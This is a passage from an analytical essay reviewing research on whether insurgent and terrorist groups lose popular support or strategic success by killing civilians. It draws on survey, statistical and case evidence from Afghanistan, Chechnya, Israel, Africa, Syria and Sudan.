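Lyall and colleagues explain this by intergroup bias, the tendency to judge members of one's own group more kindly. They call the resulting leniency a "home team discount". When a foreign soldier kills a Pashtun farmer, his neighbours may conclude that foreigners don't care about Pashtun lives. When a Taliban bomb kills him, they may think the war left the Taliban no choice, or that there would have been no bomb if the foreigners had stayed at home.

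The reports of harm fit this explanation. About 37 per cent of the men said ISAF had harmed them or their families, and 33 per cent said the Taliban had. Yet in its own records, ISAF blamed the Taliban for 89 per cent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010, and the United Nations blamed them for 83 per cent of civilian deaths. The survey also counted damage to property, which explains part of the gap, and ISAF had reason to undercount its own victims. But some villagers probably blamed ISAF for bombs the Taliban had planted.

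The experiment's main weakness is that it randomised the endorsements but not the harm. ISAF fought hardest where the Taliban were strong, so the men it harmed may have been more sympathetic to the Taliban to begin with. Lyall and colleagues adjusted for territorial control, earlier violence and aid, but no adjustment can rule this out. Shaver and Shapiro mention a related experiment that did vary the identities, by changing the ethnicity in short descriptions of harm. These changes could affect whether people approved of informing. The survey also left out women and large towns.

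If Afghans really did judge the Taliban this leniently, an armed group can harm the people it claims to fight for without losing much of their support, as long as its enemy is an outsider. Lyall and colleagues conclude in their 2014 summary of the results that disgust at civilian casualties was unlikely to turn Taliban supporters against the group. This leniency has limits, since years of abuse by al-Qaeda eventually drove the Sunni tribes of Anbar to side with the Americans.

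In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues used military records from Afghanistan and found that Afghans responded to harm by insurgents with more intelligence for the security forces. This may be consistent with the survey, since a man may report the commander who killed his brother and still want the foreigners to leave. A few such informers could badly damage a local cell without changing the average opinion in a survey of thousands. So a group can keep most of its popularity and still suffer for killing civilians, although probably less than if whole villages had turned against it.

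### When a government harms civilians

Much of the best evidence on indiscriminate violence concerns governments, and the findings are mixed. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) examined Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. The Russians often fired more or less at random, so Lyall could match shelled villages with similar ones that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

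Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found the opposite in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They used records of who controlled each hamlet, the smallest unit of settlement, at several points in time. Control shifted towards the Vietcong where American and South Vietnamese aircraft bombed. Condra and Shapiro take this to mean that the bombing reduced civilian cooperation with the government more than it reduced the insurgents' military strength.

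The studies measured different outcomes. Lyall measured attacks from Chechen villages. A drop in attacks could mean that the villagers had made the rebels leave, that the rebels had moved to the next valley, or that the shells had killed some of them, and none of these would necessarily give Russia lasting control. The Vietnam research measured control itself. A hamlet firmly under Vietcong control may also see few attacks because nobody is there to attack, so a Vietcong takeover could look like a success on Lyall's measure and a failure on the Vietnam one.

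The rebels' ability to protect people probably also mattered. The Vietcong governed large areas of the countryside and had North Vietnam's support. Chechen rebels in those years were weak and hunted, and a villager who joined them would have been in more danger than one who begged them to leave. The unprotected villager in the earlier worked example is in roughly the same position. This explanation is reasonable, but neither study tested it by varying the protection available to villagers.

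Even within one conflict, the effect of violence can depend on who is harmed. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2010) studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses. Suicide attacks fell when the army destroyed the homes of suicide bombers and other militants, but rose when it destroyed houses because of their location. This is stronger evidence that selective and indiscriminate violence have different effects than a comparison of Chechnya with Vietnam, because the government and the population were the same for both kinds of demolition.

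The speed of the reaction may depend on what the insurgents lack. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues matched districts with similar past violence. In Afghanistan, a typical incident in which government or foreign forces killed civilians led to about one more violent incident in an average district over the next six weeks. Violence did not jump immediately, but it stayed higher for six months. Errant air strikes in other areas had no visible effect. The researchers think the killings helped insurgents recruit, which takes time, whereas violence should rise within days if civilians give government and foreign forces fewer tips. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, although Condra and Shapiro later reported a short-lived one there.

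We can't simply apply these studies to killings by rebels. A government that angers a village can usually send more soldiers, and it keeps its taxes and its army whatever the villagers think. A small rebel group that angers the village hiding it may lose its shelter. The group is also more likely to benefit from the home team discount, so the same atrocity may provoke less anger against it, but whatever anger there is may hurt it more.

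### Public opinion after terrorist attacks

Most people who react to a terrorist attack have only heard about it, and their reaction depends partly on what they are told. Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, mentions later research in which just telling people that their country suffered more violence than its neighbours could lower support for violent groups.

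Amélie Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023), covers 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. On average, terrorism made people more hostile to groups they associated with the attackers, more conservative, and more inclined to rally behind their government. The changes were small and varied a lot between studies.

Many of these studies surveyed people in Western countries or Israel after Islamist attacks. Few respondents would ever have hidden a fighter or given him money, so their anger could hurt the attackers only by making it easier for a government to act against them. Some of the hostility also fell on Muslims who had nothing to do with the attacks. Kydd and Walter think a group might set out to provoke this kind of reaction.

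## Comparing outcomes across many groups

Civilians may be furious with an armed group and still be unable to stop it from getting what it wants. Political scientists compare the records of dozens or hundreds of such groups to find out how they usually fare. They have reached quite different answers, partly because they don't define success the same way. Success might mean winning power, extracting a concession, or still existing ten years later, and killing civilians could help a group achieve one of these while hurting its chances of another.

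### Twenty-eight groups and three successes

Abrahms made the best-known early count of outcomes in "Why Terrorism Does Not Work", where he also argues that people infer a group's aims from the damage it does. He took the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and compared their 42 stated aims with what they had achieved. He graded each result as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither success nor failure.

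Only three of the 42 aims, or 7 per cent, counted as successes. Two belonged to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, which forced out multinational peacekeepers in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000. The third belonged to the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state in Sri Lanka and had controlled part of its coast since 1990. Including limited successes raises the figure to 17 per cent.

Abrahms tried to be generous in judging whether terrorism worked. He credited it with every success, even if something else, such as a peace process, had contributed, and he didn't penalise groups for provoking retaliation. For comparison, he cites a study in which economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation, worked 34 per cent of the time.

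Abrahms then divided the groups by target. Nineteen attacked civilians more often than they attacked soldiers, police or diplomats, and these groups achieved none of their 28 aims. The other nine achieved three of their 14 aims. He concludes that attacking civilians is the main reason for failure, whatever a group wants.

### What the 7 per cent leaves out

Three successes are weak evidence. If they had fallen at random among the 42 aims, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance of all three going to groups that mostly attacked military targets, so chance looks unlikely. But two of the three were Hezbollah's, so only two groups succeeded at anything. If two groups were picked at random from the 28, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that both were among the nine that mostly attacked military targets.

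The groups that mainly attacked civilians also had more ambitious aims. Most of their aims were to do things like destroy Israel or turn a country into an Islamic or Marxist state, and no group in the sample even partially achieved an aim of that kind, whichever targets it attacked. All three successes were over territory. Groups that mostly attacked military targets achieved three of their five territorial aims, while groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their three. Abrahms accepts that aims matter but thinks the choice of target explains more. With only eight territorial aims to compare, it's hard to tell whether that's right.

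The State Department's list causes a different problem. It covers only groups that were still active in 2001, so a movement that had won and laid down its arms could not appear on it. Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN) bombed cafés in Algiers during the 1950s, and Algeria became independent in 1962. The sample excludes the FLN but includes the GIA, which counts as a failure. Abrahms argues that using the list keeps him from picking famous victories, and that the groups had had plenty of time to succeed. Both points are fair, but the sample still leaves out groups that had already won and stopped fighting.

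The list also leaves out groups that had already collapsed, so it can't show whether killing civilians destroys a group. The 28 groups on it had been active since 1978 on average, much longer than the eight years Cronin gives for a typical terrorist group.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The political scientist Robert Pape studied eleven campaigns of suicide terrorism and associated six with significant policy changes by the target government. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 per cent in the same period. Pape counted a campaign as a success if the attackers gained something, while Abrahms looked at whether they achieved their stated goals. Abrahms also leaves out publicity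 and recognition, which he agrees terrorism often brings.

The most serious gap is that the list includes only groups that had attacked non-combatants at some point, so the 7 per cent can't be compared with the success rate of groups that avoided terrorism.

### Comparing rebels with other rebels

Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compares outcomes across 104 rebel groups that fought civil wars from 1989 onwards. Of these, 24 used what she calls high-casualty terrorism and 80 did not. She divided their wars into 566 observations, each covering one period of one group's war.

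Fortna's *Replication Data Notes* rank five possible results for a war in any period, from worst to best for the rebels: government victory, a lapse into little or no fighting, continued war, a negotiated agreement and rebel victory. Fortna then estimated how terrorism changed the chance of each result. Her data include the rebels' strength relative to the government, their aims, and the country's income, population and political system, so she could compare groups in roughly similar positions.

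| Result in one period | Group without high-casualty terrorism | Group with it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated agreement | 6.58% | 0.98% |
| Rebel victory | 3.37% | 0% |

The percentages look small because each covers only one period. If the chance of an agreement stayed the same for five periods and nothing else ended the war first, a group that didn't use terrorism would have about a 29 per cent chance of reaching an agreement, compared with about 5 per cent for a group that did.

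The difference in outright victories is not statistically reliable. Rebel victories are rare, so all 24 groups could have failed to win by chance, and the data end before the Taliban's victory in 2021. The finding about agreements is much stronger, and it matters more in practice because few rebels can hope to take the capital.

Fortna also tested the idea that terrorism is effective against democracies, whose voters may press their leaders to give in. She found it may be less ineffective there, but terrorists still didn't win.

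All of this supports the claim that killing civilians stops groups from winning, but the evidence that it destroys them is much weaker. Fortna estimated how quickly the wars ended, using the type of model that Dugan and colleagues used for ASALA, and got a hazard ratio of 0.41. At any given moment, a war involving terrorism was 41 per cent as likely to end as a similar war without it. If backlash usually brought such groups down quickly, their wars should have been shorter.

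The two results partly overlap, because when wars end slowly, every type of ending, including an agreement, is rarer in any one period. That effect alone would reduce the chance of an agreement from 6.58 to about 2.7 per cent (6.58 × 0.41), but Fortna's estimate for the terrorist groups is well below that. This is only a rough check, since the two figures come from different models. A group that can't get an agreement also loses one of the main ways of ending a war, so its war may last longer even if the bombing does nothing to protect it from the army.

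### What counts as terrorism, and as the end of a war

Fortna's figures depend on how she measured terrorism. She used a measure from the political scientist Jessica Stanton, who recorded whether a group bombed plainly civilian targets such as buses, markets and restaurants. A suicide bombing at an army base doesn't count. Shelling a town or massacring a village with rifles and axes doesn't count either, so some of the groups she classed as non-terrorist may also have killed civilians indiscriminately.

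*Replication Data Notes* lists seven more groups that bombed only targets like power stations and pipelines, where people seldom died. They include South Africa's African National Congress, the FMLN in El Salvador and the URNG in Guatemala, all of which reached settlements in the 1990s. Fortna treats the seven as non-terrorists. That makes sense if the question is about killing people, but counting their attacks as terrorism would make terrorists' record noticeably better.

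The measure also covers the whole war. If a rebel army fights for ten years, starts to lose and only then bombs a market, it counts as terrorist from the beginning. That makes it difficult to tell whether the bombing prevented an agreement or the group turned to bombing because it had no prospect of one.

The hazard ratio of 0.41 also measures how long substantial fighting lasted, not how long an organisation existed. In Fortna's data, the Real IRA's war ends on 18 August 1998, three days after Omagh, because later fighting killed fewer than 25 people a year, but its members were attacking London two years later. The Provisional IRA's fighting ends in 1993, and Fortna changed the outcome to an agreement because the Good Friday Agreement followed within five years. Both decisions are reasonable.

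### Evidence that the violence pays

Three other pieces of research suggest that killing civilians can get a group something, even if it doesn't get the group everything it wants.

*Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) examines whether Jewish Israelis became more willing to give up territory for peace after Palestinian attacks in their own part of the country. It uses surveys taken before the six parliamentary elections from 1988 to 2006. The study compares 18 subdistricts over time to test whether opinion moved further in a subdistrict that had suffered more attacks than usual. The comparison accounts for some places always being more right-wing than others, and for changes that affected all of Israel in a given year.

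Local attacks made people more willing to make concessions, as the attackers wanted, and the effect was stronger among groups that had traditionally been right-wing. Past a certain number of deaths, further attacks made people less willing to concede. Only seven of Gould and Klor's 102 combinations of subdistrict and year had passed that point. Only in Jerusalem in 2003 had the violence left people less willing to compromise than they would have been without any attacks.

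The attacks also moved voters towards right-wing parties, but Gould and Klor show that these parties had themselves become more willing to compromise. A voter could switch to a tougher party and still support giving up more land than before.

This is a problem for Abrahms's argument, since Israel is one of his cases. If he is right, people who live near a bombing should conclude that the bombers want to destroy them and should refuse to bargain, but most of the time they seem to have done the opposite.

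But the method would miss a reaction that spread evenly across the country. A bombing in Tel Aviv is national news, and if it hardened Israelis everywhere by the same amount, the calculation would remove that change as a feature of the year. So the study is good evidence that attacks softened opinion nearby relative to opinion elsewhere, but weaker evidence about their total effect on Israel. Gould and Klor also left out Arab Israelis and settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, because the surveys had not covered them consistently. Telling an interviewer that one would trade land for peace is also far short of a withdrawal, and even further short of the destruction of Israel that Hamas sought. According to its abstract, *Does terrorism work?* doesn't assess whether terrorism is more effective than non-violent means.

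In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas argues that earlier studies looked only at concessions and overlooked whether terrorism got groups invited to negotiate. She also thinks their data were too coarse to reveal terrorism's effects, so she collected monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010, recording when governments negotiated with each rebel group and how many concessions they offered. Groups that carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get talks and received more concessions.

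Entering negotiations can be valuable to a group that the government has refused to recognise. Thomas blames governments for some of the effect, saying in a university press release carried by ScienceBlog that they help terrorists when they kill civilians while trying to crush them. In *Actually sometimes terrorism does work*, she recommends that governments protect civilians and offer concessions to moderates.

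Monthly data are an improvement because they show whether attacks and talks occurred close together, but they don't show which caused which. A group that expects talks may attack more to win better terms. A war may also intensify, increasing both bombings and diplomacy. Outside peacekeepers alone are a less likely explanation for the talks, because Hinkkainen Elliot, Polo and Reyes, in *Making Peace or Preventing It?*, found with similar African data that large deployments of UN troops were not enough by themselves.

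In *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2013), Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman studied negotiated settlements in more than a hundred African insurgencies since the Cold War. They report that as rebels killed more civilians, a settlement became more likely at first, and then less likely. A passage by Wood and Kathman, reprinted in The Dish's *Does Rebel Brutality Work?* (2014), puts the turning point at roughly 400 civilian deaths a month. That is about one Bentalha massacre every month, using the higher count for Bentalha. Few rebel groups can have killed on that scale, so the exact turning point probably depends heavily on those few.

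Wood and Kathman explain the curve's downturn through bargaining, although backlash could produce the same shape. They argue that attacks on civilians shift bargaining power from the government to the rebels, so the government offers more. After enough such gains, the rebels expect to win outright and start rejecting offers. If that's right, the groups that kill the most civilians miss out on settlements because they are overconfident, and public anger need not play a part.

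This almost directly contradicts Fortna, who found that agreements nearly disappeared when rebels used terrorism. Wood and Kathman found agreements more likely when rebels killed civilians, at least up to a very high level. Different definitions could explain much of the disagreement. Wood and Kathman would count an African rebel group that massacred villagers but didn't bomb public places as brutal, while Fortna would count it as non-terrorist. If that group reached a settlement, it would support Wood and Kathman's finding and also improve the record of Fortna's non-terrorists.

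### Whether killing civilians shortens a group's life

Unlike these studies, Muhammad Asif Nawaz's 2017 doctoral dissertation, also called *How Terrorism Ends*, directly examines how long groups survive. He followed 480 terrorist groups active between 1980 and 2011. He measured each group's lethality (the average number of civilians it killed in its home country) separately from its activity (the average number of attacks it carried out).

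Groups that killed more civilians ended sooner, and groups that attacked more often lasted longer. Nawaz thinks lethality gives a group a bad reputation, which reduces its support. He found that a bad reputation was correlated with a group's end, using a model meant to account for how violence and popular support affect each other.

This is the best statistical support here for the idea that killing civilians destroys groups. The two findings also fit together fairly well, because a group that sets off many bombs but kills few people shows that it is still active without causing widespread outrage. Nawaz mentions that the IRA gave warnings before its bombs to keep casualties down.

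However, 29 per cent of the groups never attacked civilians, and another 43 per cent did so only one to five times. The average result may therefore reflect tiny groups, which often vanish after a few attacks, more than organisations like the GIA. A group's decline may also cause its attacks on civilians, because a failing group may switch to easier targets, as in the Angolan research that Kalyvas reviewed. And a government may hunt the deadliest groups hardest whether or not the public has turned against them.

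Nawaz names al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Pakistani Taliban as the two groups most active against civilians. Both still existed when his data ended in 2011, and al-Qaeda in Iraq, renamed ISIS, captured Mosul in 2014. Two exceptions don't refute an average, but these matter to anyone deciding how much to rely on backlash because they were among the most dangerous groups in the data.

Nawaz's results don't necessarily contradict Fortna's. She recorded only whether a group used deadly terrorism, so her terrorist category doesn't separate how lethal a group was from how active it was, and in Nawaz's data those two traits are associated with opposite outcomes. Her groups had also all become strong enough to fight a civil war, while many of his never did.

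### Why the answers differ

| Study | Violence it measures | Outcome it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahms | Attacking civilians more often than military targets | The group's stated aims | None achieved |
| Fortna | Deadly bombing of civilian places at any point in the war | How and when the war ended | Fewer agreements, longer wars |
| Gould and Klor | Attacks in the respondent's own area | Willingness to trade land for peace | Higher, up to a point |
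| Thomas | Number of terrorist attacks | Talks and concessions | More of both |
| Wood and Kathman | Civilians killed by rebels | Negotiated settlement | More likely, up to a point |
| Nawaz | Average number of civilians killed | Lifespan of the group | Shorter |

Weakness alone could produce several of these results. A group with few fighters may bomb markets because it can't take on soldiers, and it would probably have lost anyway. This is a serious problem for Abrahms, who didn't adjust for strength. Fortna did measure strength, but on a five-step scale from "much weaker" than the government to "much stronger". A band of a few hundred men and an army of several thousand might both be rated "much weaker", even though the smaller one could be more inclined to terrorism and more likely to fail.

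*How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* (Aronson, Huth and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this gap matters. The draft paper uses 1,928 yearly observations from 1975 to 2014, including the number of fighters on each side and whether the rebels had a safe place to shelter. Secure shelter inside the country greatly reduced the rebels' risk of defeat, but they needed both shelter and a large force to win or gain concessions. These results held after accounting for how both sides treated civilians. Governments that deliberately killed civilians were no worse at defeating rebels, except in very extreme cases. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such wars depend mainly on civilian goodwill.

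Weakness is a less convincing objection to Thomas and to Wood and Kathman, because weak groups should get fewer concessions, not more. The concern with these studies is that rebel strength, rather than the killing of civilians, may explain the concessions, since a large, active rebel force kills more civilians and also threatens the government in other ways.

Extreme aims can distort the comparison in a similar way. A government can give a region autonomy and remain in office, but it has no comparable compromise to offer an Islamist or Marxist movement that wants a revolution. If groups with extreme aims are also more willing to kill civilians, they will fail for reasons that have little to do with whom they kill. Fortna allowed for this by separating groups that wanted independence from those that wanted to transform society and those with more moderate goals. These categories are sometimes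 rough. South Sudan's main rebel movement counts as fighting for independence, for example, although for much of the war it said it wanted to change Sudan as a whole.

The periods studied may also make violence against civilians look less successful than it has been. Nawaz's data start in 1980 and Fortna's in 1989, after most colonial wars had ended. France could withdraw from Algeria without losing its own state, but the Algerian generals who fought the GIA had no other country to withdraw to. Hezbollah's two successes were also against foreign troops who could leave. Including the colonial wars would add victories by groups that killed civilians. It might not change Fortna's comparison much, though, because movements that largely avoided terrorism also won colonial wars.

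### Surviving without winning

Fortna's two findings are easier to reconcile if a group needs less to survive than to win. A few hundred committed people, some money and a place to hide may be enough to keep a war going. To win, the group usually needs a government willing to trust it with a share of power, or an army large enough to take power by force. A market bombing may do little damage to the group's ability to survive but make winning much harder, for instance by causing so much anger that a president is afraid to sign an agreement.

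Some members of an armed group may prefer an endless war to an agreement, because they live off the war or would face prison after it.

Surviving longer also doesn't seem to bring victory closer. Aronson and colleagues found that, among insurgencies that lasted at least a year, the longer ones had no better outcomes. The most common ending was for the rebels to just stop fighting, without a defeat or a deal. The Tamil Tigers had fought for decades, and by 2002 they held territory and had negotiated a ceasefire. In 2006, Abrahms counted them as one of his three cases of success. That year the Sri Lankan government launched an all-out offensive, and in May 2009 the army surrounded and killed the last of their forces. Fortna's data record the war as a government victory.

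## Checking what the group depends on

An armed group can survive the hatred of people whose help it doesn't need. Al-Qaeda in Iraq suffered far more when the tribes of Anbar turned on it than when most Jordanians did, because the tribes had been sheltering its men. To predict what a backlash will do, we have to know what the group depends on and who could take it away.

In *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008*, Christopher Paul and Colin Clarke studied all 30 insurgencies that began and ended between those years. They confirmed that popular support mattered, but the best single predictor of government success was the ability to cut off the insurgents' "tangible support". RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), a summary of the same research, lists this as personnel, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. Friendly villagers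 can provide all of these, but so can a foreign government. The finding may partly reflect that governments already winning can more easily close borders and seize supplies.

Where a group's money comes from affects how much a backlash hurts it. Suppose two groups each spend $10 million a year. One gets $8 million from sympathisers and $2 million from smuggling gold, and the other gets $2 million from sympathisers and $8 million from gold. If both carry out a massacre and their sympathisers halve their donations, the first group loses 40 per cent of its income and has to dismiss fighters or start robbing people. The second loses 10 per cent and can probably carry on.

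### Recruits, sponsors and reputation

Researchers disagree about why outside money would make a group more brutal. Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) emphasises who joins. A rebellion that starts poor can offer recruits little except promises, so it attracts people who believe in the cause and will wait for their reward. They tend to discipline one another. A rebellion with diamonds, drugs or a rich patron can pay immediately, which attracts people who want quick gains and are hard to discipline.

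Two of his main cases fit this well. Uganda's National Resistance Army began in 1981 with a few dozen men, lived on food from villagers and set up elected village councils. Rhodesia's intelligence service created Mozambique's Renamo, and South Africa later supplied it. Renamo kidnapped recruits and killed villagers on a large scale.

Peru's Shining Path only partly fits Weinstein's argument. Its branch in the coca-growing Upper Huallaga valley was less disciplined than the rest of the movement, as he would expect. But disciplined fighters follow orders, and their leaders may want a massacre. In April 1983, after local people had killed one of their commanders, committed Maoists from the main organisation killed 69 peasants in and around Lucanamarca, including children.

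In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), Salehyan, Siroky and Wood focus on leaders' incentives. Rebels funded by a foreign state don't need to collect money from the population, so they have less reason to win people over. But the sponsor can stop paying, and some sponsors care more about atrocities than others. Salehyan and colleagues expect more restraint from rebels whose backers are democracies with strong human rights lobbies, and less when several states pay, because no single state can then control the group. They found strong evidence that the character of the sponsor affects how rebels behave.

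The form of support may also matter. In a doctoral thesis, Mehrl distinguishes "hard" and "soft" delegation, which give sponsors different amounts of control over the rebels. Only hard delegation increased deaths in combat, and only soft delegation increased rebel violence against civilians.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what rebels do when a sponsor stops paying them. If leaders' incentives determine how rebels treat civilians, the rebels should treat villagers better, because they now need them. If Weinstein is right, the men who joined for money are still in the group and may rob the villagers instead.

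Fortna, Lotito and Rubin (2018), in *Don't Bite the Hand That Feeds*, add what they call legitimacy costs. Terrorism damages a group's reputation, but this hurts the group only if it depends on the goodwill of people who disapprove of terrorism. A group that sells drugs, for example, can keep its customers after bombing a market.

### What the funding data show

To test this, Fortna, Lotito and Rubin compared rebel groups in civil wars by how they paid for the fighting. They looked at foreign support and at income from natural resources such as gems, drugs, timber and oil. Nobody has good records of what villagers give to rebels, so they treated groups with neither source of funding as the ones that relied most on civilians.

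Groups that lived on lootable resources, which are easy to seize and sell, used terrorism more than groups that relied on civilians. The result for foreign sponsorship was weaker. The researchers don't claim to have cleanly identified a causal effect, and other explanations are possible. A group that starts bombing markets may lose its donors and then turn to drugs. Drugs and gems are also easiest to smuggle where the state is weak, and a weak state could affect how rebels fight in other ways. Inferring reliance on civilians by elimination is also crude, because a group with one small gold mine may still get its food, shelter and recruits from the people nearby.

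Belgioioso (2023), in *Rebel Financing and Terrorism in Civil Wars*, used the same approach on 204 rebel groups between 1989 and 2009, but measured how much of their killing was terrorism:

share = civilians killed in terrorist attacks ÷ (those civilians + people killed in battle)

A group that kills 30 civilians in terrorist attacks and 70 soldiers in a year scores 0.3. Rebels killed only combatants in about 59 per cent of the yearly records, and in a quarter they killed more civilians through terrorism than combatants in battle.

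On this measure the pattern is nearly the opposite. Groups with outside backers, whether foreign states or other organisations, did a larger share of their killing through terrorism than groups that relied on civilians. Income from natural resources made no detectable difference to that share, although it did make a group more likely to use terrorism at all, as Fortna, Lotito and Rubin had found. Belgioioso's explanation is that a mine or a coca field can't be moved, so rebels who exploit one have to get along with the people nearby. Money from abroad doesn't tie them to a place.

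The explanation is reasonable, but the disagreement makes it hard to say whether a gold mine or a foreign patron does more to make a group less dependent on civilians.

Some outside backers seem to restrain the groups they fund. Belgioioso estimates that support from diasporas and non-governmental organisations reduced the intensity of terrorist killing by about 32 per cent on average, though with a wide margin of error. She estimates that support from other rebel groups raised it by 11 per cent. She cites a convicted bomber from the Provisional IRA, which got most of its weapons from the United States until about 1977. He said that "bad politics plays bad in the bars and in the clubs of New York", where the group raised money, and that its warnings before bombings were partly for that audience. ASALA had similar donors but still bombed Orly airport.

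### Needing some civilians and killing others

In *Carrots, sticks, and insurgent targeting of civilians*, Asal, Phillips and colleagues (2018) studied 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012 and found that holding territory and providing social services were both associated with more terrorism. Groups that do these things are closely involved in civilians' lives, which suggests that a group's dependence on civilians doesn't reliably protect them.

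They also found that groups tended to use terrorism after governments had used force against them, but only if the group had at least 1,000 members. About 70 per cent of the groups were that large. This is a reason to doubt that terrorism is mainly a weapon of groups too weak to do anything else.

Polo and González argue that rebels may use terrorism because they depend on civilian support. They point out that terrorist tactics helped al-Qaeda in Iraq rally Sunnis and the Taliban rally Pashtuns. Even al-Qaeda's North African branch, the successor to Hattab's GSPC, told its fighters to marry local women to strengthen ties with the population.

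The two views are compatible if the group depends on one set of people and bombs another. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, relied on Sunnis and bombed Shia. So we need to know which civilians a group depends on, and whether they mind what it does to others.

All this research explains which groups choose to attack civilians, not which groups survive doing so. That choice could make backlash look weaker than it is. If groups that would suffer badly from public anger foresee it and hold back, the groups that do attack will mostly be those that can withstand it. We could then learn little from their survival about what would happen to a typical group that attacked civilians.

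Renamo shows how long a sponsor can sustain a brutal group. It fought until 1992, when it signed a peace agreement after South African help had dwindled and a severe drought had made food scarce. It never took power, but it survived the war as a major party and won nearly 38 per cent of the vote in the 1994 parliamentary elections.

Income that doesn't depend on villagers can also fail, because rebels may still need a road or a harvest to earn it. Tominaga and Lee (2021), in *When Disasters Hit Civil Wars*, write that natural disasters can easily cut off resource income. Conrad, Greene and colleagues (2019), in *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration*, distinguish rebels who smuggle resources from those who extort money from producers. They argue that smuggling leaves a group more mobile and better able to withstand repression, which could prolong a war without bringing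 victory closer.

### The Taliban: winning while unpopular

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 after many years of attacks that killed civilians. In January 2018 one of their bombers detonated an ambulance full of explosives on a crowded Kabul street and killed about a hundred people. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 45 per cent of the civilian casualties it recorded in 2020 to the Taliban.

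In the Asia Foundation's 2019 survey, 85 per cent of Afghans said they had no sympathy for the Taliban. Interviewers asked the question directly in a dangerous country and couldn't work freely in areas the Taliban held, so the true figure may well have been lower. But the Taliban were clearly unpopular in much of the country they would soon rule.

The Taliban mostly didn't live among the people they bombed in Kabul. Their leaders had a refuge in Pakistan, and their money came from foreign donors and from taxes on opium, trade and mining. Many of their fighters came from rural districts where Taliban courts settled disputes and people had grievances against foreign troops and the government. The Taliban depended on those districts, so a revolt across the rural south like the one in Anbar would have been a serious threat, but the bombings in Kabul didn't set one off.

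The Afghan government depended even more on its American backers. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its forces. As soldiers and contractors left in 2021, the Afghan air force lost most of the mechanics who kept its aircraft flying, and many army units surrendered or went home. RAND's *How Insurgencies End; Key Indicators, Tipping Points, and Strategy* (2010) had reported that governments tend to lose when they lose outside support mid-campaign. By mid-August, Kabul residents who opposed the Taliban no longer had a government to inform.

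### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham: winning with more restraint

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. It had grown out of the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, whose bombings had killed civilians earlier in the war. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and spent the following years building a government in the north-western province of Idlib.

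Millions of people lived in the area, many of them displaced from other parts of Syria. HTS taxed their trade, including goods arriving from Turkey, and needed doctors, engineers and aid agencies to run the area. It still jailed and tortured opponents. When residents protested against this in 2024, HTS arrested some of them but also released prisoners and promised reforms. If a foreign patron had supplied everything it needed, it would have had less reason to make concessions.

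The final offensive began on 27 November 2024. HTS took Aleppo within days and publicly assured Christians and other minorities that they would be safe. Some towns let its fighters in after negotiations. HTS entered Damascus on 8 December.

Restraint probably made surrender easier, but the government was also exceptionally weak. President Bashar al-Assad's soldiers were poorly paid and demoralised, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, which had fought for Assad for years. Turkish troops stationed in Idlib had helped protect HTS from a government assault since 2020. The restraint also had limits. In March 2025, fighters aligned with the new government massacred Alawite civilians on the coast.

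HTS and the Taliban both defeated governments whose foreign backers had left or could no longer save them. HTS had largely given up bombing civilians, but the Taliban had not. Restraint therefore isn't necessary for victory, though two cases can't show how much it helps.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces: sponsors and atrocities

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) are a Sudanese paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed militias in Darfur. They staged a coup with the army in 2021, then went to war with it in April 2023. According to AP's *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan*, the fighting has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced about 13 million.

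Violence against civilians helped the RSF take territory. *UN experts' report accuses Sudan’s warring parties of atrocities against civilians* (Vanessa Ghanem, 2025) describes how the RSF consolidated control of most of Darfur in 2024 by methods that included attacking displaced people, committing widespread sexual violence and inciting communities against one another over disputed land. Where the RSF aimed to drive people out, it had little need for their cooperation, so Kalyvas's argument about obedience doesn't apply.

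In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. More than 100,000 people fled, and survivors described fighters shooting civilians in their homes and in the streets. United Nations investigators said the events bore "the hallmarks of genocide". Arab News' *UN finds Rapid Support Forces and its allies committed almost 90% of* (2026) reports that the UN Human Rights Office verified 546 incidents of sexual violence across 16 of Sudan's 18 states since the war began, and attributed about 87 per cent of them to the RSF and its allies. Many more incidents must have gone unrecorded, so the figures are better evidence of who was responsible than of the total number.

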